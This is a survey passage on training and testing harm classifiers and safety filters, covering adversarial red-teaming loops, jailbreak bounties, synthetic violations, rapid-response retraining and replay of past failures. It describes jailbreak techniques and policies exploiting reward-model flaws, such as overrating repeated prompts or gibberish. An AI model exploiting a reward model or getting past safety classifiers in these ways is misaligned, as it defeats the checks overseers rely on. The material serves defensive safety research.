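When an attacker stops finding violations, one response is to train it alongside the policy. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) did this with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter model, starting the attacker on about 1,700 prompts written by people. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the prompts that had worked before, and the policy answered them. The attacker then trained on the new prompts that worked, while the policy trained on its own safest and most helpful answers.

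The attacker's prompts produced violations 29.7% of the time against the policy's first version and 31.9% against the second, but the rate then fell to 20.3% and 10.2%. Ge and colleagues stopped there because so few violations made it hard to collect enough training data for another round. They suggested adding human red-teamers or other kinds of attack.

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to conversations of up to five turns, where an attacker can hide its purpose by approaching it gradually. Guo and colleagues updated both the attacker and the policy over three rounds. The final attacker succeeded 74.5% of the time against the original Zephyr-7B policy, and 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% of the time against the versions from rounds one, two and three. Each round therefore reduced the success rate by less than the one before. They say that their attacks depend on hand-made templates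 and can't go beyond what the templates cover.

A more recent method, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses several existing attackers instead of one to attack the policy in three ways. It then searches automatically for the best way to train the policy on the successful attacks. *ReSI* accepts an update only if the policy becomes safer without becoming much worse at following instructions or answering harmless requests. On each of the four models tested, the run ended after one to three accepted updates because no further candidate passed.

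The policies could still be made to produce many violations. X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several turns and was not used in the training, succeeded on 86% of harmful requests on average before the updates and 31% afterwards.

The violation rate of Safin-1, one of the four models, depended heavily on the attacker. Before this training, Safin-1 gave a fully harmful answer to one of 400 HarmBench prompts, but X-Teaming got such answers for 103 of 159 requests. After training, X-Teaming still got them for 69. These counts include only answers that the judge gave its worst rating, for completely fulfilling the harmful request, so they are hard to dismiss as ambiguous. ARES used a different model, but this result is a good reason to doubt that a low find rate means only borderline cases are left.

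### Nobody updates the judge

MART, MTSA and ReSI leave the judge unchanged. MART uses two reward models from the Llama 2 project, MTSA uses an existing reward model and an existing safety classifier, and ReSI uses GPT-4o. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a single model as both attacker and defender, but an external judge with written rules scores the results. ARES repairs its reward model but not the judge that guides the search, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this judge limits what the method can find.

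The judge is itself a harm classifier, with its own systematic errors. If it misses some kind of violation, the attacker gets no reward for producing it and isn't trained to find more. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one score for the success of an attack rewards the attacker and penalises the defender. An error in that score therefore distorts the training of both. In MART, a harmful answer that scores as safe and helpful can also become a training example for the policy.

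Ge and colleagues had people check their judge, on a set of adversarial prompts. These are the shares of answers that each found harmful:

| Model | Safety reward model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 31.4% | 17.2% |
| After MART | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 5.6% |

Violations fell by a factor of 6.5 according to the reward model, but by a factor of about two according to people. The reward model overstated harm before training and understated it afterwards, which may mean that the policy drifted towards the reward model's mistakes. But the reward model also understated harm for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had not trained against it, so it may simply miss the subtler violations that well-trained models make. On a second set of prompts, it still overstated harm after MART, at 6.9% against 4.9% according to people.

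Judges also make the opposite mistake and count failed attacks as successes. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, attacked the safeguards of a financial-services system and found that the judge could count more successes than manual checks confirmed. Sometimes the answer broke a different rule from the one under attack. That may not matter to a general harm classifier, which should flag the answer anyway. Counting a correct refusal as a success is worse, because it adds a harmless example to the training data labelled as a violation.

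As real violations become rarer, attacks wrongly counted as successful also make up a larger share of what red-teaming finds, so a team needs to check its results more carefully once the policy is already safe than it did at the start.

Unlike methods that keep the judge fixed, *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains it along with the attacker and the defender, on the grounds that a fixed judge can't provide reliable safety training for long. But a judge that learns still needs correct labels. If it learns only from the models' own labels, it may confirm its own errors, as the jailbreak detector did when Piet and colleagues retrained it too rarely.

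### Attacking the classifier directly

An attacker can also ignore the policy's weaknesses and train purely to fool the classifier. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with reward models for general answer quality. They needed answers that the target model overrates, and they found them without human labels by using a second reward model for comparison. Their attacker learns to solve

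$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y)\big] > T(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker, $R_1$ the target's score, $R_2$ the second model's score and $T(x)$ the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt $x$. They used values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that both models score at 2 is worth −18 to the attacker. An answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −1 is worth 11. The attacker therefore looks for answers that only the target likes.

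It found that one leading reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on these three models. Language models were less reliable judges. For one of the three models, people confirmed 83% of the attacks but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

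Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retraining it from scratch. They then attacked it again, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit its errors.

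The same search should work on a cost model, by looking for answers that it scores as harmless but a second cost model scores as harmful. But a model can become more robust to strange answers without getting better at recognising harm. The repaired reward model was 85.1% accurate on RewardBench's safety comparisons, against 85.4% for ordinary training.

The method also can't find answers that both reward models overrate. Two rounds of attack tripled the compute used for training, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse. The researchers think this was probably because the attacks were too similar.

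### Attackers settle on a few tricks

An attacker trained only to succeed often produces similar attacks, because repeating a trick that works earns as much reward as inventing another. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that attackers trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat nearly the same successful attack.

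Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this while an attacker and a defender trained against each other. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar content lie close together. For each harmful request $b$, Tava took the average distance $d_b$ between pairs of attacks and compared the trained attacker with the untrained one:

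$$\text{diversity retained} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

After 24 updates, diversity in three separate runs had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting level, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The decline wasn't steady, and in two runs diversity rose well above its starting level before it fell. The exact figures may not carry over to other systems, because the test used only 26 requests and one pair of models. Still, a team that counted only successful attacks would have thought its red-teaming was improving, even though each new success was less useful for training the classifier.

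Beutel and colleagues first had a language model write many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success, so that one trick couldn't satisfy them all. They found that the attacker still learned only a few tactics, so they let it make several attempts in a row and rewarded each successful attempt for differing in style from earlier ones. This produced considerably more varied attacks that still worked. MTSA also rewards variety, and ARES gets some variety from its lists of parts and its limit on weights.

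### Learning the red team's style

A classifier can learn the wrong thing even from varied attacks. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a classifier that would almost never miss a description of someone being injured in a story. People wrote passages to fool the classifier, first unaided and later with software that helped them rewrite text, and Redwood trained the classifier on the passages that succeeded.

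The classifier became better at resisting these attacks, but Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that the training didn't reduce the failure rate on randomly sampled text. After about 40 minutes of trying, a researcher wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The team suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognising the contractors' writing style and raising its injury estimate for that reason alone.

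A classifier with this fault would do well on held-out red-team data and badly on the violations a real policy produces, so a fair test needs violations from another source. RewardBench provides such a test for ARES, since the Safety Mentor didn't write the benchmark's examples. The repaired reward model improved greatly on RewardBench, which suggests that it learned more than the mentor's style.

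The contractors' examples were also mostly borderline. Redwood had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, and the easiest way was to make the injury faint or indirect. The classifier still had clear failures, but the contractors had little reason to look for them. When a red team reports mainly ambiguous cases, its instructions may therefore be the reason. ARES is less prone to this because its weights rise faster for more serious harm.

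Redwood's classifier was small by current standards, and it failed to learn even from the attacks it trained on. It let through more than 99% of the software-assisted rewrites in its validation set, although 79% of the equivalent training examples were violations. A larger model might have learned more about injuries and relied less on style.

Redwood Research also blames its schedule, which updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the software. As a result, many contractors found a simple tactic and repeated it. The team recommends collecting many small batches and retraining after each. Repeated tactics would then soon stop working, as would passages the classifier could recognise by their style. Contractors would have to write violations that look like ordinary text, which are the most useful for training. If they aren't skilled enough, the classifier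 may learn only to resist their particular attacks.

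## Can violations be written to order?

Red-teaming works by making the policy or the classifier fail, so it finds less as they improve. A language model can instead write violations directly from the content rules, much as ARES's mentor supplied a harmful answer with each attack. This works even if the policy refuses every harmful request, because the violations come from a different model. But the classifier's accuracy then depends on how well that model imitates real violations and how completely the rules describe them.

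The term "synthetic negatives" can refer to either harmful or harmless examples. In reward-model research, the harmful answer is often the rejected one in a pair, and so the "negative", whereas in classifier research harm is usually the positive class and a negative is harmless. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "near-boundary negatives" for harmless requests that closely resemble violations. This report uses "synthetic violations" for the harmful kind and "near-miss harmless examples" for the harmless kind.

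### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a filter built this way. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content to block and the content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list also covers harmful topics outside chemistry, such as phishing scams, because this filter has only one job. The rest of the process has four steps:

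1. A language model that has been trained to help but not to refuse writes requests in every category. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another language model removes any refusals that slipped in, since a refusal labelled as a violation would mislead the classifier.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase the examples, or wrap them in known jailbreaks. These changes preserve the meaning, so the labels still apply.
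4. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless text and trains one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

Adding harmless examples written from the allowed list improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the general harmless pool. This is probably because the added examples made a lower threshold possible. A team wants the lowest threshold that keeps false positives under some limit. If harmless chemistry questions score 0.9, the threshold has to be higher than that, and a violation that scores 0.6 gets through. If training lowers those questions' scores to 0.3, the threshold can drop to 0.4 and the filter catches the violation.

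### How well the filters worked

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending a total of 4,700 hours by Sharma and colleagues' estimate (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they were attacking refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

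A later version, for chemical weapons, had a much longer allowed list and more training data. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same policy without a filter. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Its mistakes were concentrated near the forbidden subject. It wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test, but 1.5% of those in an easier test.

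These figures describe two different systems. Bounty participants attacked the prototype, while the 95% comes from testing the improved method on attacks that software assembled, largely from known tricks. Sharma and colleagues also tried the improved method on a sample of the human attacks. It let fewer of them through than the prototype, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

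The January 2026 successor still learned from synthetic data. Its main changes were to judge the prompt and answer together and to use the two-stage design described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic flagged |
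|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer judged separately | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Judged together, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe as first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version is probably the most robust, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the final version needs only 3.5% as much as the first. The rebuilt version of the 2025 design in the first row flagged only 0.073% of traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported in 2025, so the new design did not account for most of the fall. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this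 took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why synthetic data helped OpenAI once and hurt it once

OpenAI's experiments from 2022 had more mixed results. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to a training set of about 90,000 public ones, which raised the classifier's area under the precision–recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 on production traffic. In a separate test, they had GPT-3 generate twice as many examples as their labelled dataset contained, and adding these made the classifier worse.

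Label quality is one likely reason for the difference. Many of the curated examples came from handwritten templates, in which the words filled in determined the label. The team labelled the bulk examples according to their prompts, so any response to a prompt for a violation was labelled a violation, whatever GPT-3 had written. If 2% of the labels in the original dataset and 20% of the new ones were wrong, adding two new examples for every old one would give a combined error rate of 14%.

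The curated and bulk examples were also added to different kinds of data. The curated examples supplemented public data that matched OpenAI's traffic poorly, which left a lot of room for improvement. The bulk examples went into a large dataset that people had already labelled carefully. Markov and colleagues point out that many studies reporting benefits from synthetic data started with only a handful of labels.

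Anthropic's experience fits this explanation. Besides filtering out refusals, Sharma and colleagues dropped automated red-teaming as a source of synthetic data in their later version. Its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisier. The 2025 generator was also much more capable than GPT-3 and probably made fewer mistakes, but no experiment has separated the effect of a better generator from that of better filtering.

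Even the curated data didn't improve every category. The score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093, although this could be chance, since a random sample the size of the validation set would contain only about 14 such items. OpenAI then added 60,000 real production items, which raised the score for hate by another 0.29, to 0.843, more than twice the gain from the synthetic examples.

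### What a matched pair teaches

Some of OpenAI's templates varied only the subject of a sentence. "[Subject] is selfish" is hateful if the subject is an ethnic group, but harmless if it is a "black blanket". Markov and colleagues had found that their classifier gave high hate scores to text containing words such as "black". It should have flagged "I hate black people!" but not "I hate black cats!". They believe the contrast between subjects taught the classifier that neither a negative word nor the name of a group is hateful on its own.

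An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the content rules forbid encouraging people to gamble, and the training data contains this pair:

- **Violation:** "My friend wants to quit online baccarat. What should I say to keep him betting?"
- **Near-miss harmless example:** "My friend wants to quit online baccarat. What should I say to keep him from betting?"

Imagine a very simple classifier with two features. Let $t$ be 1 if a request is about gambling, and let $h$ be 1 if it asks for help to keep someone gambling. The score is

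$$s = b + w_t\,t + w_h\,h,$$

and the classifier flags anything above zero. If all the harmless training examples are about other subjects, such as cooking, then $t$ and $h$ are both 1 for every violation and both 0 for everything else. The weights $b=-2$, $w_t=4$ and $w_h=0$ then classify every example correctly, with scores of 2 and −2. So do $b=-2$, $w_t=0$ and $w_h=4$. The training data gives no reason to prefer the second set, although the first has learned only to detect the topic.

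The near-miss example has $t=1$ and $h=0$. The topic detector gives it a score of 2 and wrongly flags it, while the other classifier correctly gives it −2. The two requests in the pair differ only in $h$, so their scores differ by $w_h$. The classifier can get both right only if $w_h$ is positive, which means it has to use the feature that makes the request harmful.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a policy on similar pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy. This training sharply reduced the policy's refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary.

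A classifier can also learn a shortcut from how answers are phrased. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a public dataset in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled harmless. A classifier trained on it can learn that the language of refusal means safety, and may then pass an answer that apologises but gives the instructions anyway. The first-round Safe RLHF policy produced such answers. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that explain the danger or suggest an alternative. These show that a safe answer doesn't have to be a refusal, but not that an answer that sounds like a refusal can be harmful. Showing the latter would take a pair of answers with the same apology, only one of which goes on to comply.

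Matched pairs of violations and harmless examples can teach a classifier new shortcuts if the two sides differ in some irrelevant way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, drew on 155,769 harmless counterparts that used the same sensitive vocabulary as violations. These counterparts are built around real laws, court cases and agencies, and are written from the viewpoint of a defender or scholar. If violations in the training data seldom mention laws, cases or agencies, the classifier could learn that naming a law makes a request harmless, which an attacker could easily exploit.

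### Turning one failure into a thousand

A team can generate violations from rules alone, but if it has observed even one failure, it can use that as a model for more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six jailbreak strategies. They gave a language model one successful example of each strategy and had it summarise the trick, then apply it to other harmful requests. This produced up to 1,000 variants per strategy, which they used to retrain Llama Guard 2 as a prompt filter.

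The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. Against modified versions it hadn't seen, such as the same trick in a different code, the factor was more than 15. The researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so the improvement didn't come just from blocking more.

Variety seems to account for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues repeated the original examples until the dataset was equally large, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% for the full set of variants. The choice of generator mattered less. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often with variants from the strongest model than with those from the weakest.

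This could greatly reduce the labelling that rare violations require. With the well-behaved Pong agent, finding one violation would take about 100,000 labels, compared with 12 million to find 120. The reduction applies separately to each kind of violation, and someone still has to notice the first example. Peng and colleagues assume that a service could identify successful jailbreaks after the fact, but acknowledge that this may be too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

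Ming and colleagues put the idea into production at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. For each new threat, staff collect at least 30 examples, and several language models expand them into about 4,000, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new style of jailbreak, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, the system applies the style to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the style alone doesn't predict the label. If the threat is a new topic, all the harmless examples are on that topic and come close to violating the policy without doing so.

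The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about in eight attempts, along with some of the easier ones. The test sets came from real customer traffic, plus a few harmless cases written by staff. These are the results for two of the threats:

| Threat | Recall before | Recall after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
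| Encouraging gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original classifier missed most requests that encouraged gambling and, for the other threat, flagged two-thirds of harmless role-play. Training only on the difficult examples gave worse results, with a recall of 89.9% and a false-positive rate of 8.8% for gambling.

Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language the generators write poorly, so the synthetic data was poor.

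*DARWIN* (2026) uses an automated attacker that continually improves instead of observed failures. A classifier trained on its attacks averaged 95.0% recall on nine benchmarks. This approach is closer to red-teaming and shares its limits.

### Do synthetic violations resemble real ones?

The main objection to synthetic violations is that a classifier may learn the generator's style instead of what makes text harmful. Redwood's classifier seems to have learned its contractors' style in a similar way. Examples from a language model could vary even less, because it can produce thousands with the same stylistic patterns.

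Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found repetitive wording in synthetic toxic text. One model used the same swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human-written data appeared 6,080 times. The researchers used each dataset to train a model that rewrites toxic text politely. Models trained on synthetic text scored 5% to 11% lower than those trained on human text when both datasets came from the same source sentences. When the synthetic text was based on film reviews instead, they scored 25% to 33% lower, largely because their rewrites preserved less of the original meaning.

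The researchers blame the narrow vocabulary, but their figures support this only weakly. The model trained on the synthetic dataset with the fewest distinct insults, 293, left 37 different insults in its test output. The model trained on human text left 34, and a model whose training data had 342 distinct insults left 45. Classification may also depend less than rewriting does on having seen every insult.

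Other evidence suggests that the gap can be small when synthetic text stays close to real text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) had language models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and found no significant difference between how the tested models handled 184 of the rewrites and how they handled the originals. It excluded the other 16 because OpenAI's moderation classifier no longer rated them harmful, and they may have differed most from the originals. The study also tested how models respond to harmful text, not how well a classifier learns from it.

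Synthetic text isn't always easier to handle than human text, either. In *NodeSyn* (2026), carefully structured synthetic questions about self-harm led to more flagged exchanges than either human-written or generic synthetic questions did. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 samples from six language models, and the detectors did worse on text from newer versions. A classifier trained on one generator's output may therefore need new examples when people start using another.

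In the most relevant tests, researchers train a classifier on synthetic violations and then try it on real ones. Ming and colleagues tried theirs on customer traffic, and its high recall is good evidence that it had learned more than the generators' style. But they developed their synthetic data from real failures, so the result is weaker evidence about violations written from rules alone. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they hadn't used for training. Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against their best probe, although these were recorded attacks aimed at other systems.

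Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and included 2,500 prompts from human red-teamers in the test. Some classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large model did as well on the test as fully trained ones, despite much higher validation loss. A team that chose its classifier by that loss could therefore have rejected a good one. The test included only human prompts that led to answers an earlier output classifier, itself trained on synthetic data, had judged harmful, so any attack that classifier missed was absent.

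Experiments with images suggest the same. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) finds that results vary much more with small synthetic training sets than with small real ones, so it recommends using far more synthetic examples. It also warns that real and synthetic images may not overlap at all, so a classifier needs testing on real data before anyone relies on it for safety. OpenAI's failed experiment suggests that a larger synthetic dataset helps only if its labels are good.

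None of these tests can detect a harm that the content rules leave out. If nobody thought to write a rule against it, the generator won't produce examples, and a test set written from the same rules won't contain any. Real traffic might. Ming and colleagues look for such gaps by measuring how far each conversation $x$ is in meaning from the ten most similar training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big).$$

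Here $N(x)$ is the set of those ten examples, and $\phi$ is an embedding model like the one in Tava's measure of diversity. The cosine is 1 for two texts whose embeddings point the same way, so a high score means the conversation is unlike anything in the training data. The system also scores the training examples against one another, and keeps the conversations that score higher than 99% of them. It groups these conversations by similarity and shows staff any group with at least 30 members.

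The choice of measure affects which new harms are caught. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also updates its classifier when it detects unusual prompts, but in tests by Ming and colleagues it never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation, which looked like ordinary text. Their own measure can also miss harms, since one that appears only a few times will not form a group of 30. They say customers find most gaps in topic coverage, as when a bank notices gambling requests getting past the filter.

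## How much do stored past failures help?

A team whose policy used to be unsafe has labelled examples of real violations from earlier rounds. Mixing these into new training data, which is called replay, can stop a classifier from forgetting old harms, but it helps less with harms that the old data doesn't contain.

### A separate model for danger

The agents that Lipton and colleagues studied forgot about catastrophes once they had learned to avoid them. Their remedy, first posted in 2016, is called intrinsic fear, and a toy game named Adventure Seeker shows how it works. The player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each turn, the player moves left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the current position. A player who goes past either edge falls, and the game ends. A good player goes right when low on the hill and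 left when close to the top.

An ordinary deep Q-network quickly learned to play this way, but with more training it started moving right from every position and fell off again. The rewards probably encouraged this, since they rise all the way to the edge, and an agent with few recent falls to learn from has little evidence that moving past the edge is bad.

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the danger model, which has its own data. After each fall, the last five positions go into a danger store and the earlier positions from that game go into a safe store. The danger model trains on batches drawn half from each store. It learns to estimate $F(s)$, the probability that a state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a few moves. The agent's own network then learns from a target that includes a penalty for danger:

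$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from each action $a'$. The first two terms make up the ordinary target, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the hill, Lipton and colleagues used $\lambda = 40$. A position with a danger score of 0.5 therefore subtracts 20 from the target, while the agent can earn at most about 1 per turn.

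The half-and-half batches keep the danger model from forgetting. In the earlier example where catastrophes had shrunk to 0.01% of an agent's data, a random batch of 32 examples would include a catastrophe only about once in 300 batches. A danger model's batch of 32 always has 16 danger states, however long ago the last fall was. Because this overrepresents danger, the scores need the log-odds correction before anyone reads them as probabilities. Catastrophes are rare, so storing all of them takes little space.

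On the hill, every agent with a danger model stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training the agent's own network on its past catastrophes more often, but this worked no better than ordinary training. They concluded that the agent needs a danger zone in which it is penalized before it reaches the catastrophe.

The size of that zone matters. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some danger models gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to recover. Agents survived longer when the danger model gave moderate scores, often between 0.1 and 0.5, to mildly dangerous states. On Atari games, the method reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent earned more points while dying about as often as before.

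The penalty reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1, it lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in that zone. If $\lambda$ is 40 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. Staying out of the danger zone is harder for a chatbot, because a helpful one often has to answer harmless questions that closely resemble forbidden ones.

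The agents' own reward estimates deteriorated in these experiments, so the results don't show that harm classifiers forget. They are better evidence for using a separate classifier, with a permanent store of failures, to protect a policy that forgets.

An agent with intrinsic fear must still suffer some catastrophes to learn from. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, 2025) instead supplied 38 short sequences of an agent approaching danger and 38 of safe movement. They tested this on a simulated pavement, where stepping into the road ends the episode. Agents with a low or medium penalty threshold lasted 129 and 135 steps on average, compared with 115 for an ordinary agent, but they almost never reached the goal. A danger model that gives false alarms everywhere can make an agent less safe. Agents trained with single images instead of sequences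 lasted only 61 steps, because they were penalised slightly at every step and could best avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) stores failures from language models that reason before they answer. During training, a safety classifier checks the reasoning as it unfolds. If the classifier flags two consecutive points, the system saves the opening part of that reasoning so that the policy can learn to recover from it. The store therefore won't contain the failures that the classifier misses.

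### Do harm classifiers forget too?

Two studies of classifiers for abusive text measured forgetting directly. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, disguised online comments in nine ways, such as writing "id10t" for "idiot". They trained one classifier on the nine disguises in sequence and another on all of them together. After training, the first classifier was 78.3% accurate across all nine disguises and the second was 85.9% accurate. The first classifier's accuracy also depended on the order of the disguises, ranging from 74.1% to 80.5% over four sequences.

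Their own method also trains on the disguises in sequence. It replays a few stored examples and has a language model add notes on what the disguised text probably means. Its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 84.7% without the stored examples and 82.0% without the notes. The notes helped more than the stored examples, probably because the notes look similar whichever disguise a comment uses.

The second study, *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, found much worse forgetting. Its classifier learned from comments about religion, then gender, then three other subjects. Its final accuracy on news comments was 12.9% without stored examples and 64.2% with a store of 500 randomly chosen ones.

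The low figure overstates the danger for most harm classifiers. This classifier had to name the subject as well as recognise hate, because hateful comments about religion and about gender counted as different classes. Each of the five subjects had the same number of test comments, so a classifier that always named the latest subject could score at most 20%. Much of the drop may have come from losing the ability to name the earlier subjects. The 7.6 percentage point loss in the experiment by Kang and colleagues is probably a better guide for a classifier that only has to decide whether something is harmful.

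Both studies had plenty of violations at every stage, and the old kinds disappeared only because the researchers withheld them. The studies are therefore good evidence of forgetting, but they don't show what happens when violations of every kind become rare.

Varying the stored examples worked better than repeating them. In the second study, replacing some words with related ones from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, raised accuracy on the news comments from 64.2% to 76.2%, and on two other datasets from 15.5% to 46.7% and from 25.7% to 43.4%. Choosing replacements at random worked almost as well as choosing ones that suited a hateful or harmless comment, so the gain seems to have come mostly from the variety itself. In the *Rapid Response* experiments on jailbreaks, new variants of an attack were also far more useful than copies of it.

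### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Old failures can also help a team find new ones. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested this in simulation on a humanoid learning to stand and a racing car learning to avoid walls. A typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had taken fewer than 300,000. Random testing for as many episodes as the training took would reveal two or three falls, far too few to train a network to predict them.

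Earlier versions of the humanoid had fallen much more often, and the training records included those falls. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a network that estimates the chance of a fall from a given starting pose. The network also takes as input how far that version of the agent had progressed in training and how much random noise was in its actions.

They explain why this should work with a simplified model. Suppose the probability of failure is the product of two parts:

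$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

Here $g(x)$ measures how hard the starting situation $x$ is, and $h(\theta)$ measures how prone a version $\theta$ of the agent is to fail. An old version that fails 1,000 times as often as the current one provides 1,000 times as many failures per episode for learning $g$. The current version's $h$ is still hard to estimate because its failures are rare, but a search for failures can work without knowing $h$. If $g$ is 0.8 for one pose and 0.2 for another, the first pose is four times as risky for every version of the agent.

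To find a fall, the researchers drew 10,000 random starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. For driving, they drew 1,000 random tracks at a time. They compared this with random testing and with an exact replay of the starting situations that had led to failures in training. The table gives the median number of episodes before a failure, across five agents in each setting:

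| Method | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Exact replay of old failures | about 10,000 | no failures found |
| Predictor trained on old failures | 33 | 5 |

For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Drawing 100,000 poses at a time instead of 10,000 reduced the median number of episodes from 33 to 11.

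Exact replay did worse because an agent can learn to handle the particular situations it failed in without becoming safe in similar ones. For one of the five humanoids, none of the old situations caused a fall. The predictor, however, could pick out new poses that resembled the old failures. Generalising from old failures was about 300 times as efficient as replaying them.

Replaying stored failures exactly is more useful for training a classifier than for testing an agent. Once a policy has learned to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, repeating the request reveals nothing new. But the recipe it gave last year still breaks the content rules, so it remains a valid training example. Training on it again can keep the classifier from forgetting that kind of violation, even if it teaches the classifier little about other harms.

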